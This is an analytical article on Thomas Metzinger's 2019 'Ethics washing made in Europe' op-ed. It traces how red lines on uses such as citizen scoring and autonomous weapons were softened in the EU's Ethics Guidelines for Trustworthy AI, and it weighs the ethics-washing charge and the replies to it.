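# Thomas Metzinger's "Ethics Washing Made in Europe" and the Red Lines Dropped from the EU's AI Ethics Guidelines

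## The expert group, its guidelines and Metzinger's place in it

In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger published an op-ed in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* about the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which he had helped write. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 52 advisers appointed by the European Commission, had just presented the guidelines in Brussels. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), Metzinger called them a compromise he was not proud of. He alleged that industry pressure had removed the "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and that companies were cultivating debates about ethics to hold off binding law.

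### The group and its task

The Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, published a strategy for AI in April 2018. The strategy aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure an adequate ethical and legal framework. It led to the creation of the expert group, as Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

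Investment was a large part of the group's brief from the start. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), the senior official Khalil Rouhana told members on 27 June 2018 that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in AI investment and had to correct this. The goal was to invest €20 billion a year after 2020. Rouhana also stressed fundamental rights and European values. Officials wanted ethical guidance that organisations could put into practice and that was not "overambitious or theoretical".

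The ethics also had a commercial purpose. Metzinger told the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre in 2021 that the reasoning was that if American and Chinese technology could not be trusted on ethical grounds, trustworthy technology could become Europe's selling point. He thought the basic European idea was exactly right.

On 14 June 2018, the Commission announced that it had picked the 52 members from nearly 500 applicants (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). It asked them to write ethics guidelines for the people and organisations that build or use AI, and then policy and investment recommendations for the EU's institutions and member states. Advice on new binding rules belonged in the recommendations.

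The schedule was short for a group of that size. Members had six months from their first meeting to draft the Guidelines and three more to revise them. They published the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the December draft) on 18 December 2018, and a six-week public consultation brought in more than 500 comments. The group met nine times before it gave the final text to the Commission in March 2019, and the text was published on 8 April. Smuha reports heavy criticism of the timetable, some of it from members.

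In November 2018 the group interrupted its other task, the discussion of legislation, because it feared the ethics text would be late, according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* (2019), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English. The interruption did not delay the group's recommendations. Commission officials had told members at the first meeting to expect them in summer 2019, and the group published them on 26 June. In them it asked the EU to explore binding regulation.

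### Who sat in it

The number of industry members depends on whether trade association representatives are included. In his March 2019 slides, hosted on the European Parliament's website, Metzinger counts 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and notes that only four of the 52 were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta also count 23 from companies, but they add three from trade associations, for a total of 26, or half the group. Since Metzinger's figures add up to 52, he must have counted those three under academia or civil society.

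The larger number is the better measure of industry's weight. One of the association members was Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, a Brussels lobby for 65 large companies, including Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and her seat is hard to count as civil society. In *Europe steps up focus on regulating AI* (2018), the trade site Telecoms.com worried instead that the private sector had too little presence. It sorted the members into finer categories and counted 15 from universities and seven from technology companies.

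The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, also came from business. The Commission chose him, and Rouhana announced the appointment at the first meeting. He chaired the boards of the packaging company Huhtamaki, the media company Sanoma and the IT firm Netcompany, and sat on the supervisory board of the German software company SAP. SAP's AI expert, Markus Noga, was also a member of the group, and SAP was represented through Digitaleurope as well, so Klöver and Fanta count the company as present three times. Ursula Pachl, who sat in the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that industry dominated the group, and found it remarkable that no academic expert on data protection had a seat.

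Smuha defends the mix on the grounds that companies would be the ones applying a voluntary text, so they needed to be in the group. She also points out that the group had to aim for consensus and vote only as a fallback, so no camp could simply impose its view. But a camp with half the seats can also withhold its consent from a sentence it dislikes, and a deadline makes that refusal more effective. Any member could have declined to sign and written a dissenting opinion, and nobody did. Metzinger therefore signed the text he attacked in the press a few weeks later, although its first page carried a notice that members did not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

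### What the Guidelines contain

The Guidelines call AI "trustworthy" if it is lawful, ethical and robust. It must comply with applicable laws and respect ethical principles even where no law requires it to. It must also be technically and socially robust, because a system built with good intentions can still do harm when it fails.

From there the text moves from the abstract to the concrete. The first chapter sets out four principles, which the group drew from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. In the second chapter the group turned these into seven requirements:

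- human oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and stay in control of the system
- robustness, which includes security against attack and a fallback plan
- privacy and the proper handling of data
- transparency about the data, the system and the business model behind it
- fairness, which covers both unfair bias and access for people with disabilities
- the good of society and of the environment, future generations included
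- accountability, with audits and a means of redress

The third chapter is an assessment list, a set of questions with which an organisation checks its own system against the requirements.

Explicability, for example, is the principle that people should be able to find out what an AI system does and why. It leads to the transparency requirement, which consists of traceability, explainability and communication. One part of communication is that people need to be aware when they are interacting with an AI system, according to the official page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In the assessment list, this becomes the question of whether the developer has told users, through a disclaimer or in some other way, that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human being.

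A developer who has not done so answers "no", and the Guidelines, which have no legal force, attach no penalty to that answer. The Commission had asked for a voluntary text, and its expert groups cannot make binding rules. Existing law, such as data protection law, still applied to AI systems, and the group added a statement that it did not mean the Guidelines to replace or deter regulation. The EU's binding law on AI, the AI Act, came five years later.

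The Commission did arrange a trial of the checklist. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, organisations could test it on their own systems and give feedback through a survey, interviews or an online forum. The group presented the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020, and it is still a self-assessment.

Klöver and Fanta, who were critical of the process, found the Guidelines far more concrete than earlier voluntary codes, which had mostly gone no further than words like "transparency" and "responsibility". They singled out the advice to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before developing it. The last section of the Guidelines gives examples of what AI might do for society, followed by a short list of "critical concerns", which is what remained of the red lines. The list includes covert AI systems (systems that people may mistake for a human being), the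 tracking of individuals, and lethal autonomous weapons.

### Metzinger and the red lines

Metzinger was professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz. He made his name in the philosophy of mind, above all with *Being No One* (2003), where he argued that there is no self, only a model of one that the brain produces. He also worked in applied ethics, and he wanted the expert group to take seriously the question of whether machines could one day be conscious, which drew on both fields. He represented the 850 universities of the European University Association in the group, according to the author's note on Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's later article, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* (2020).

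Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining the red lines. At the group's first meeting, some members had already raised military uses of AI and the desirability of setting limits. Metzinger and Bergmann held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring (rating people's general conduct or character), automated identification of individuals by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Towards the end, Metzinger also worked on other passages, some of them with the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In a blog post on 9 April, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) wrote that none of their joint work had reached the final version. He also recommended Metzinger's op-ed and shared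 his disappointment.

A red line is a use of AI that is ruled out whatever its benefits. Most ethical principles can conflict, though, and someone then has to weigh them against each other. For example, an algorithm whose decisions people can understand may be less accurate than an opaque one. The Guidelines let a developer trade some accuracy for explainability, or the reverse, as long as the choice is reasoned and documented.

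Suppose that a city wants to score its residents' general conduct and can show that the scores would cut benefit fraud by a third. If citizen scoring is judged by weighing its benefits against its harms, the saving counts in its favour and the harm to privacy and dignity counts against it. With enough safeguards, the city might be allowed to go ahead. A red line against citizen scoring would prohibit the scheme regardless of the saving.

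In the final Guidelines, the group wrote that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that a system should not go ahead in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledges in his slides that such situations can arise, directly below his complaint that there are no non-negotiable red lines any more. With a red line, the rule-makers name the forbidden use in advance. Under the Guidelines' general clause, each developer decides whether its own project has an acceptable trade-off, and a developer with money in the project has every reason to conclude that it does.

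### Ethics washing

Metzinger did not coin "ethics-washing", the other term in the dispute. Wagner had already written of it among technology policy makers in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). One of Wagner's examples, which appears in DataEthics' *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation*, is a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference audience how ethically the company was acting, while avoiding any responsibility for its data protection scandal.

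Metzinger's slides define ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid, deter from or substitute for policy making or regulation. This is broader than Smuha's definition, which is using ethical principles as a substitute for binding rules, because it includes debates that only delay a law. Metzinger also told Klöver and Fanta that politicians, as well as companies, sometimes use a show of ethics in place of regulation.

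Both definitions depend on purpose, which makes the charge hard to prove, as a dispute in Germany that same spring shows. Facebook had given the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for a research centre on AI ethics. Metzinger told the European University Association's conference that nobody believed the initiative was sincere, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). Christoph Lütge, the head of the centre, answered that it had no obligation towards Facebook and that the outcome is what counts for ethics, whatever a company's motives. But a good outcome would not answer Metzinger's complaint, because sound ethics work can still be used to delay a law. At the same conference he called the Guidelines both "strongly industry-dominated" and the best thing on the planet, and the two claims are compatible under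 his definition.

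## How the red lines were removed, version by version

The group removed the red lines in two steps. In 2018, before publishing any official text, it turned a list of forbidden uses into a list of concerns. Between December 2018 and April 2019, it rewrote those concerns and moved them to the back of the document. The first step was the bigger change, and it is harder to trace because the earlier draft became public only through a leak.

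### Before the December draft

Metzinger gave two accounts of what he and Bergmann had put on their list. In the op-ed he named the use of lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, any AI that people can no longer understand and control. The list he gave Klöver and Fanta lacks that last item but includes facial recognition, AI in disguise and research on autonomous weapons. He presented neither list as complete. A ban on research would stop companies from developing autonomous weapons, which a ban on their use would still allow.

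The item about understanding and control would have applied most widely. Many machine-learning systems produce results that their developers cannot explain, so a strict reading would have excluded a good part of what the industry was selling. The list the group published in December has nothing like it. The closest thing is the principle of explicability, but developers may trade off explainability against accuracy.

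A leaked early draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a post by Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in the group's workshops. The section was a non-exhaustive list of applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". Freshfields quoted the heading and the rule but not the items on the list. The rule, as quoted, leaves no room for weighing benefits.

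In the draft that the European Commission published on 18 December 2018, the corresponding section is titled "Critical concerns raised by AI". The group began by admitting that its members had held lively discussions and "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed areas raised concerns. It added that it might shorten or edit the list later, and that Europe had to look for a balance between what people can do with AI and what they should do with it, a kind of balancing that a red line rules out.

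Neither "red line" nor "non-negotiable" appears anywhere in that chapter. Klöver and Fanta correctly reported in April that both expressions were missing from the final version, but the group had taken them out of the list more than three months earlier. In the consultation, which the European Commission extended from 18 January to 1 February, the group asked the public for specific input on how far the areas raised concerns, but not on whether Europe should rule any of them out. Only people who had come across the leak knew that a ban had been considered.

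### Who wanted the words out

Metzinger wrote in the op-ed that the chairman, Ala-Pietilä, first asked him in a gentle voice whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Then, he wrote, many industry representatives, together with other members who wanted a "positive vision", insisted on deleting "red lines" altogether. The published draft already lacked both phrases, so these exchanges probably took place in the second half of 2018.

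Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that industry members, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of Digitaleurope, were keen to play down the risks of AI. Pachl said Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure that "red lines" were removed from the document. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Both witnesses were on the losing side. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were also jointly responsible for drafting the group's policy recommendations, and their preliminary talks had already become heated. But both witnesses were in the room, they represented quite different interests, and they agree on the main point. The accusation is also consistent with Digitaleurope's position elsewhere, as Klöver and Fanta report that it saw little need for stricter laws. Bonefeld-Dahl's silence is not an admission, but it means that the person best placed to dispute Pachl's version has not done so.

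Calling the opposition "industry" oversimplifies it. Bergmann, who wrote the red lines with Metzinger, came from a company himself, and Metzinger's own account includes members who objected because they wanted a more optimistic document, regardless of who employed them. Two years later, Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre that mainly business representatives had stifled the more serious ethical approaches, and "mainly" seems about right on this evidence.

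### From December to April

The December draft listed the critical concerns in its first chapter, after the ethical principles and before the requirements for developers. The chapter's closing guidance was to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern". In the final text, which the European Commission published on 8 April 2019, the concerns come after the assessment list, in a section that begins with examples of AI's opportunities. A developer can therefore work through the principles, the requirements and the assessment list without reaching them. The group also replaced the call for vigilance with advice to reduce risks where appropriate and in proportion to their size.

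All five entries survived the move.

| Entry | December draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Headed "identification without consent". Unless existing law or core values clearly justify it, the default assumption is that people have not consented. | Headed as identifying and tracking individuals. Existing law must clearly warrant it, and any consent it relies on must be meaningful and verified. |
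| Covert AI systems | A human "always has to know" whether the other party is a machine. Whoever controls AI could otherwise manipulate people on an unprecedented scale. | People "should always know" if they are directly interacting with a machine. The warning about manipulation is gone. |
| Citizen scoring | Large-scale scoring of moral character by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy. | The same warning covers private actors too. Any scoring needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair. |
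| Lethal autonomous weapons | Grave concerns and support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position, with a note that such weapons can reduce collateral damage. | The same concerns and the same support, without the note. |
| Long-term risks | Names three possible developments, explains the danger of each, and asks for investment in understanding them. | Asks for regular assessments. The named developments are in a footnote. |

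Not every change weakened the guidelines, and the April text is firmer than the December draft on autonomous weapons. The group dropped the draft's example of the good such weapons might do, "saving selectively children". It supported the Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018 in both versions, but did not say in its own words in either that Europe should not build or use these weapons.

On identification, the practical difference is small. If a shop wanted to recognise passers-by with a camera, the December wording required the owner to presume that they had not agreed. Under the April wording, the owner needs a legal basis and, if that basis is consent, a way of getting it that is more than a formality. Both wordings are hard for the shop to satisfy, while a police force acting under a statute could satisfy either. The April version dropped the presumption in the individual's favour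 and removed the word "consent" from the heading.

The concern about covert AI survived the revisions best, because the group also addressed it outside the list. In the second chapter of the final Guidelines, the group wrote that AI systems should not present themselves to users as human, and that people have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system. This is close to the red line Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted, except that it is voluntary.

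The clearest loss is a sentence about citizen scoring that is easy to miss because it was never on the list of concerns. In the December draft's paragraph on citizens' rights, the group wrote, "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The sentence allowed no exceptions, so it was effectively a red line, although that term had already been removed. The same paragraph said that citizens should have a right to know about any automated treatment of their data by government bodies, and that those bodies should systematically offer them an opt-out. In April the group cut all of this. The final paragraph says only that AI could harm citizens' rights and that these need safeguarding.

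The group had a reason to change the sentence. Read literally, it would cover school marks and penalty points on a driving licence, which the December draft itself treats as ordinary practice. It was also hard to reconcile with the entry on scoring a few pages later, where the group's heading objected only to mass scoring "without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights". But the group could have narrowed the ban, for instance to general scores of a person's moral character, which the entry already described. Instead it kept the conditional passage and dropped the categorical one. Under the April text, a city could score its residents' general conduct, which the December sentence had ruled out entirely, if it had a clear justification and the measures were proportionate. A city that expects to save money on benefit fraud will think it meets both conditions.

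The final Guidelines also contain none of the planned worked examples. The group had intended to adapt its checklist to four cases, which Freshfields listed as healthcare diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. In a passage of the op-ed that Häggström quoted, Metzinger called the first selection of abstract principles "at least acceptable" but said that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". That criticism is fair for the case studies. The group could not have written one on police profiling without stating at what point profiling becomes unacceptable, which a list of principles can leave open.

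Metzinger also wrote in the op-ed that three red lines were deleted completely and the rest watered down, but he did not name the three. Every entry on the December list remains in April, so he cannot have meant whole entries from that list. Either the three were deleted before December, and probably included AI beyond human understanding, or he was counting the three long-term dangers the group moved into a footnote.

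### The quarrel over long-term risks

The subsection on long-term risks had different opponents. The December draft called it "highly controversial" among members, a stronger phrase than it used for the rest of the list. It named three developments:

- artificial consciousness, meaning systems that have subjective experience
- artificial moral agents, which reach their own moral judgements and act on them
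- artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision, each generation building a more powerful one

Long footnotes gave the reasons for concern. Conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, and some might need rights. Artificial moral agents could make it harder to hold humans responsible. A self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values as it changed itself, even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

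The group conceded in the draft that all of this was speculative and perhaps very improbable. It justified including the subsection by arguing that a small chance of an enormous harm can matter as much as a large chance of a moderate one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of harming a billion people, for example, has the same expected toll as the certainty of harming a million. The argument is weak because this calculation requires a known probability, and the group said in another footnote that science cannot compute one for "black swans", very rare events with a very high impact. The group proposed spending money to reduce the uncertainty. A member who thought the scenarios belonged to science fiction had little reason to accept that, especially in a practical guide for developers.

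According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics in particular took that side, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and both threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Klöver and Fanta quote neither of them and don't say who described the threat, so their account is weaker evidence than Pachl's accusation, which has a named source. The December draft took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project whose paper lists Floridi as first author and Dignum as a co-author. If the threat was real, the group risked losing two of the people behind its ethical framework shortly before the deadline.

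Klöver and Fanta point out that Floridi had recently wanted to advise Google on its ethics board. That tie to industry does not explain the objection, since many academics without one thought that talk of superintelligence distracted from the harm AI was already doing. The dispute over this part of the text, which Metzinger lost, seems to have been among scholars.

The final list kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, which mentions black swans and recommends regular assessments. Klöver and Fanta therefore went too far when they wrote that the section had disappeared completely. Metzinger also went too far when he said in the op-ed, as excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, that the Guidelines "ignore long-term risks". The group did remove the explanations and the request for investment. It put the examples in a footnote, where it wrote that some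 people count artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence among such concerns, while "many others believe these to be unrealistic". Neither the paragraph nor the footnote gives the arguments for worrying.

### "Absolute" rights and named bans

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the final text exempts "absolute" rights such as human dignity from any balancing. The December draft was weaker on this point. In its passage on conflicts between principles, the group wrote that "there is no set way to deal with such trade-offs" and advised readers to return to the principles and to the rights in the EU treaties. The group made its statement about rights firmer while cutting its one flat prohibition on scoring.

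The statement is weaker than the prohibition, though, because a critic who uses it against a scoring scheme must first show that the scheme violates dignity. The Guidelines give little help with that. The entry on scoring describes freedom and autonomy as endangered, and the final text adds non-discrimination. The group did allow developers to weigh autonomy against other principles. Its own example of a conflict is predictive policing, which may prevent crime but relies on surveillance that intrudes on people's liberty. An official who wants to score citizens can therefore accept that dignity is absolute, say that only autonomy is at stake, and weigh it against the benefits of scoring.

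Unlike a list, a general rule can cover a practice that nobody had thought of in 2018, and the group was right to expect that any list of uses would need updating. But the group could have included both. A named ban also makes a violation easier to prove, because an outsider only has to establish the facts. A journalist can find out whether a city scores its residents on their general conduct, but the city's lawyers can always dispute whether that score offends human dignity.

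## Metzinger's argument and the replies to it

In the op-ed, Metzinger objected to the loss of the red lines, attacked the idea of trustworthy AI, accused industry of using ethical debate to delay regulation, and called for others to take over that debate. Several of the replies came from people who had worked on the Guidelines with him.

### Can an AI system be trustworthy?

Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces this objection to a distinction between trusting and relying. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is annoyed when it fails. If a friend promised to wake her and didn't bother, she may also feel betrayed. On the standard view in philosophy, this possibility of betrayal distinguishes trust from reliance. Some philosophers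 add that a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to do what they expect. An alarm clock can't do that, and neither can a loan-scoring system, however accurate.

The philosopher Mark Ryan, whose 2020 argument Freiman summarises, tested AI against three accounts of trust. AI fails the first, which requires goodwill, and the second, which requires moral responsibility for one's actions. It can pass the third, which treats trust as only a calculation that something will probably perform well, but Ryan thinks this is reliance rather than trust. He wanted to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

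Smuha points out that the expert group heard this objection during the consultation and answered it in the final text. The group wrote that trustworthiness also concerns "all actors and processes that are part of the system's socio-technical context", meaning the people and organisations that build, run and use it. On this reading, calling a hospital's diagnostic system trustworthy is partly a claim about the hospital and the developer. People already talk this way about bridges, since someone who trusts a bridge is trusting its builders and the engineers who maintain it. Used this way, the phrase is loose but not nonsense, and Metzinger's remark that machines are not trustworthy is no objection to it.

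Metzinger makes a better point when he writes that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI will behave unethically more effectively. For example, a regime that tracks dissidents wants facial recognition that rarely fails. The group could reply that such a system is neither lawful nor ethical, so it doesn't meet the definition of trustworthy AI. But organisations apply that definition to themselves through a voluntary checklist, which they can fill in dishonestly. Once the group had conceded that the people behind a system matter, it needed a way for outsiders to check those people, which a voluntary text could not provide.

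Freiman also warns that if people get used to calling systems trustworthy, they may start to treat the systems as responsible and lose sight of the humans whom a court could hold liable. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, one of the critics Freiman discusses, offers the car industry as an alternative model. When an autonomous car causes an accident, the manufacturer is held responsible without anyone needing to trust the car.

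Metzinger also thought the phrase had a commercial purpose. He called it a marketing narrative and "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". Researchers at IZEW, the ethics centre of the University of Tübingen, similarly found that most AI guidelines describe trust as a means to something else, such as the benefits of AI. But wanting to sell trustworthy products is not a fault, and Metzinger later endorsed the idea of making trustworthiness Europe's selling point. His complaint applies only to sellers who want customers' trust without doing anything to deserve it.

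### Buying time

Metzinger wrote in the op-ed that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time", a passage that Häggström quotes. He thought the aim was to distract the public and to prevent or at least delay binding rules. During a debate, legislators have a reason to wait for its outcome, the public can see that something is happening, and companies can carry on as before. In 2021 Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre that large European companies wanted only voluntary commitments and staged "pseudo-debates" to buy time. He thought it quite rational of them to shun legislation as the devil shuns holy water, and added that companies openly threatened to leave Europe if anyone began to regulate them.

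Companies clearly have a motive for delay. But Metzinger's definition of ethics washing, in the slides on the European Parliament's website, includes the words "in order to", so a motive and a convenient result are not enough to prove it. A company's request that the group delete "red lines" doesn't reveal its purpose. The company may want to hold up a law, but it may also think that the ban is badly drafted, want to protect one product, or believe that a gloomy document will put people off a useful technology.

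Three kinds of evidence could distinguish these cases. The best would be a document or remark in which someone states the purpose. The second is how a company acts when legislation comes up. A company that merely dislikes a clumsy ban should be willing to discuss a better one, while a company that wants delay will resist legislation too. Luciano Floridi, the group member who opposed the section on long-term risks, calls promoting self-regulation while lobbying against new laws "ethics lobbying". Digitaleurope, which backed a voluntary text and saw little need for stricter laws, at least resembles this pattern. The third is evidence that the law came later than it otherwise would have.

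On this last test the evidence favours the group's defenders. Klöver and Fanta observed that the pause in the group's talks on legislation gave Digitaleurope's members more time, but the group still delivered its policy recommendations in June 2019. It recommended exploring binding rules on the critical concerns and asked the EU to consider compulsory audits and advance oversight of AI that could seriously affect people's lives. By the time Smuha wrote her article that summer, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days. Even a failed attempt at delay, however, would be ethics washing by Metzinger's definition.

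Smuha also reports that some respondents to the consultation had already suspected ethics washing, because the December draft blurred ethics and law. The group set up a small "legal task force" to remove the confusion from the text. As a result, lawfulness became a separate component of trustworthy AI, and the group stressed that it did not mean to replace or deter regulation. These changes count only slightly in the group's favour, since a company planning to fight a law would lose nothing by signing such a statement.

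Insider testimony is good evidence of who asked for what, but much weaker evidence of why, unless the insider heard someone give the reason. Neither Metzinger nor Ursula Pachl of BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that a member had said the aim was to delay a law. Häggström agreed with Metzinger's account, but his post describes no dealings with industry members, so it adds no new evidence.

Other insiders saw the process differently. Smuha wrote that the divisions on the most controversial points often did not follow the stakeholder groups. Her examples are artificial general intelligence and the "principle of beneficence", the idea that AI should do good. They do not include the red lines, where the witnesses do describe a push from industry. As the group's coordinator, she also had reason to defend the process. *Culture by design*, by another member, treats the European AI agenda as part of a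 general process of "value negotiations", in which Europe looked for a third way between the United States and China. In 2020, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh called the group's few ethicists a fig leaf.

The best evidence that ethics talk is meant to avoid regulation comes from outside Brussels. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley whose researchers routinely heard speakers at ethics events present ethics as self-regulation needed to stave off government regulation. It also cites Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab and said in 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" was part of an effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. This makes Metzinger's suspicion reasonable, though it doesn't show that members of the EU's expert group shared the motive.

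Green calls Metzinger's story a "particularly striking account of ethics-washing in action", but he simplifies it. He says that industry representatives eager for a "positive vision" removed the red lines, and leaves out the other members who, according to Metzinger, wanted the same thing. Green then compares the episode to the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda and presented the rest as a technical problem that only biologists could judge. The comparison is only partly fair, because the expert group did put its most controversial subjects on the agenda and kept autonomous weapons in the published text, although it avoided giving a verdict on them.

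Two works from 2026 suggest ways to identify ethics washing without proving motive. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a case study of OpenAI, uses "ethics-washing" for cases where ethics helps a company's reputation but does not bind it, and product plans and release cycles determine its decisions. An outsider can test for this by looking for a profitable product that the company changed or abandoned on ethical grounds. The Guidelines would not easily pass this test, because nothing in them could force an unwilling company to change or abandon a product.

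*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) shifts attention from deceptive appearances to how ethical concerns lose influence inside organisations under competitive pressure, a process it describes as barely studied empirically. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the idea fits the expert group rather well. Officials had told members at their first meeting that Europe was falling behind in investment, and the deadline was tight. A member could have voted against red lines out of fear for European industry, without intending to delay a law. This would explain what Metzinger and Pachl saw at least as well as a deliberate strategy does, and it requires less proof.

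### Lukewarm, and the best in the world

In an op-ed, Metzinger called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also wrote that they were the best in the world on the subject, because the United States and China had "nothing comparable". He thought the text's legal basis in European fundamental values was excellent, but that its concrete recommendations failed. In his slides, he called the Guidelines an "excellent first step" towards a second phase of discussion.

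Andrea Renda, another member, defended the text in Forbes three days after its publication. In *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2019) called it "extremely ambitious" because organisations would, for the first time, test ethical principles in a large pilot instead of just listing them. He compared it with the principles of companies, governments and professional bodies, which nobody meant to enforce.

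Renda is right that the Guidelines went further than those documents, and Metzinger would agree, but this was not hard to do. Green cites a 2019 analysis that found that 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines shared much the same broad principles, and he argues that this agreement hides disputes over what the principles require in practice. The pilot was a real improvement on that because it could reveal that a question on the checklist was unclear or impossible to answer. But it could not settle which uses Europe should forbid, the omission Metzinger cared about most.

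Metzinger's charge that the group glossed over "explainability" with rhetoric is largely fair. In the slides he complains that words such as "traceability" and "auditability" cover up the problem. A bank can keep records of the data that went into its lending system, and let an inspector examine them, without being able to tell a rejected applicant why the system turned her down. The group did say that people should be able to demand an explanation when AI has a decisive influence on their lives, but Klöver and Fanta found it unclear how developers should provide one. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at TU Vienna, told them that work on the text had shown above all that explainability needed more research. Explanations that no one yet knows how to produce may be a sensible research goal, but requiring them gives developers poor guidance.

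A choice made "deliberately" need not be dishonest. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, analyse the phrase "trustworthy AI" as an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word whose meaning people leave open so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. Their example is "sustainability". One environmentalist takes it to mean investing in energy-saving technology, another takes it to mean using less energy altogether, and both can support it. In the same way, lawyers could support trustworthy AI because it was lawful, ethicists because it was ethical, and industry because it was robust.

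This explains the vagueness better than incompetence does, and it corrects Metzinger's charge of "conceptual nonsense", since a phrase can be useful because it is open to interpretation. But it doesn't clear the group. Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude from a close reading that the Guidelines favour industry's demands over those of ethics. That leaves ethicists to choose between lending industry their approval and fighting it politically. A close reading can show that the wording favours industry, but not who arranged it. Stamboliev and Christiaens also treat ethics and industry as separate camps, while admitting that the boundary is blurred in practice. Urs Bergmann of Zalando, for instance, helped write the red lines.

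### Who should draw the lines

Metzinger wanted universities and civil society to take the discussion "out of the hands of industry". He looked to the new Commission, which would start work after the summer of 2019, to set the red lines. He ruled out the United States because he thought it was morally discredited under Donald Trump, and China because of its mass surveillance. He also thought the chance to control AI even partially would be gone in a few years.

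Smuha replies that the group needed engineers and companies as well as philosophers because practical guidance had to turn principles such as human autonomy into steps a developer could take. This is a good argument for having industry help with the checklist, but a much weaker one for giving it a say over the red lines. An engineer who builds facial recognition knows how often it fails and can help lawyers define it, but that knowledge gives the engineer no special authority on whether the police should use it in a public square.

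She is more convincing when she says that critics of the Guidelines' voluntary status were blaming the wrong body, because the Commission had asked for a voluntary text. Metzinger rightly appealed to the next Commission, since only EU institutions could turn a red line into law. He told Klöver and Fanta that the rules had to be binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate.

His plan for the universities is easier to criticise. In the slides, he proposes spending 12.5 per cent of "the investment" on a European Ethics Hub and a network for teaching and spreading its results. That would be €2.5 billion a year if the investment means the goal of €20 billion a year, but Times Higher Education reports the proposal as an eighth of the EU's AI research budget, which is smaller. Metzinger also wanted every European university to have a professor of applied AI ethics. He represented universities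 in the group, and they stood to gain from his plan, just as companies stood to gain from a voluntary text.

Universities are not clearly independent of industry either. Metzinger knew this and had attacked the Technical University of Munich for taking Facebook's money. Magnus Rattray, a data scientist at the University of Manchester who shared his worry about ethics washing, told the same conference that a national AI institute could hardly avoid working with companies, because they hold so much of the data. Metzinger later told Forschung & Lehre that academic philosophy had perhaps responded too slowly in ethics, and that companies were hiring computer scientists away before they finished their doctorates.

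Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns against a related simplification. He also disdains ethics washing, which he compares to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. But he thinks critics of AI flatter themselves when they set "big bad AI" against innocent humans, since people made these systems and consumers wanted them. The same objection would apply to an account that set bad companies against good professors.

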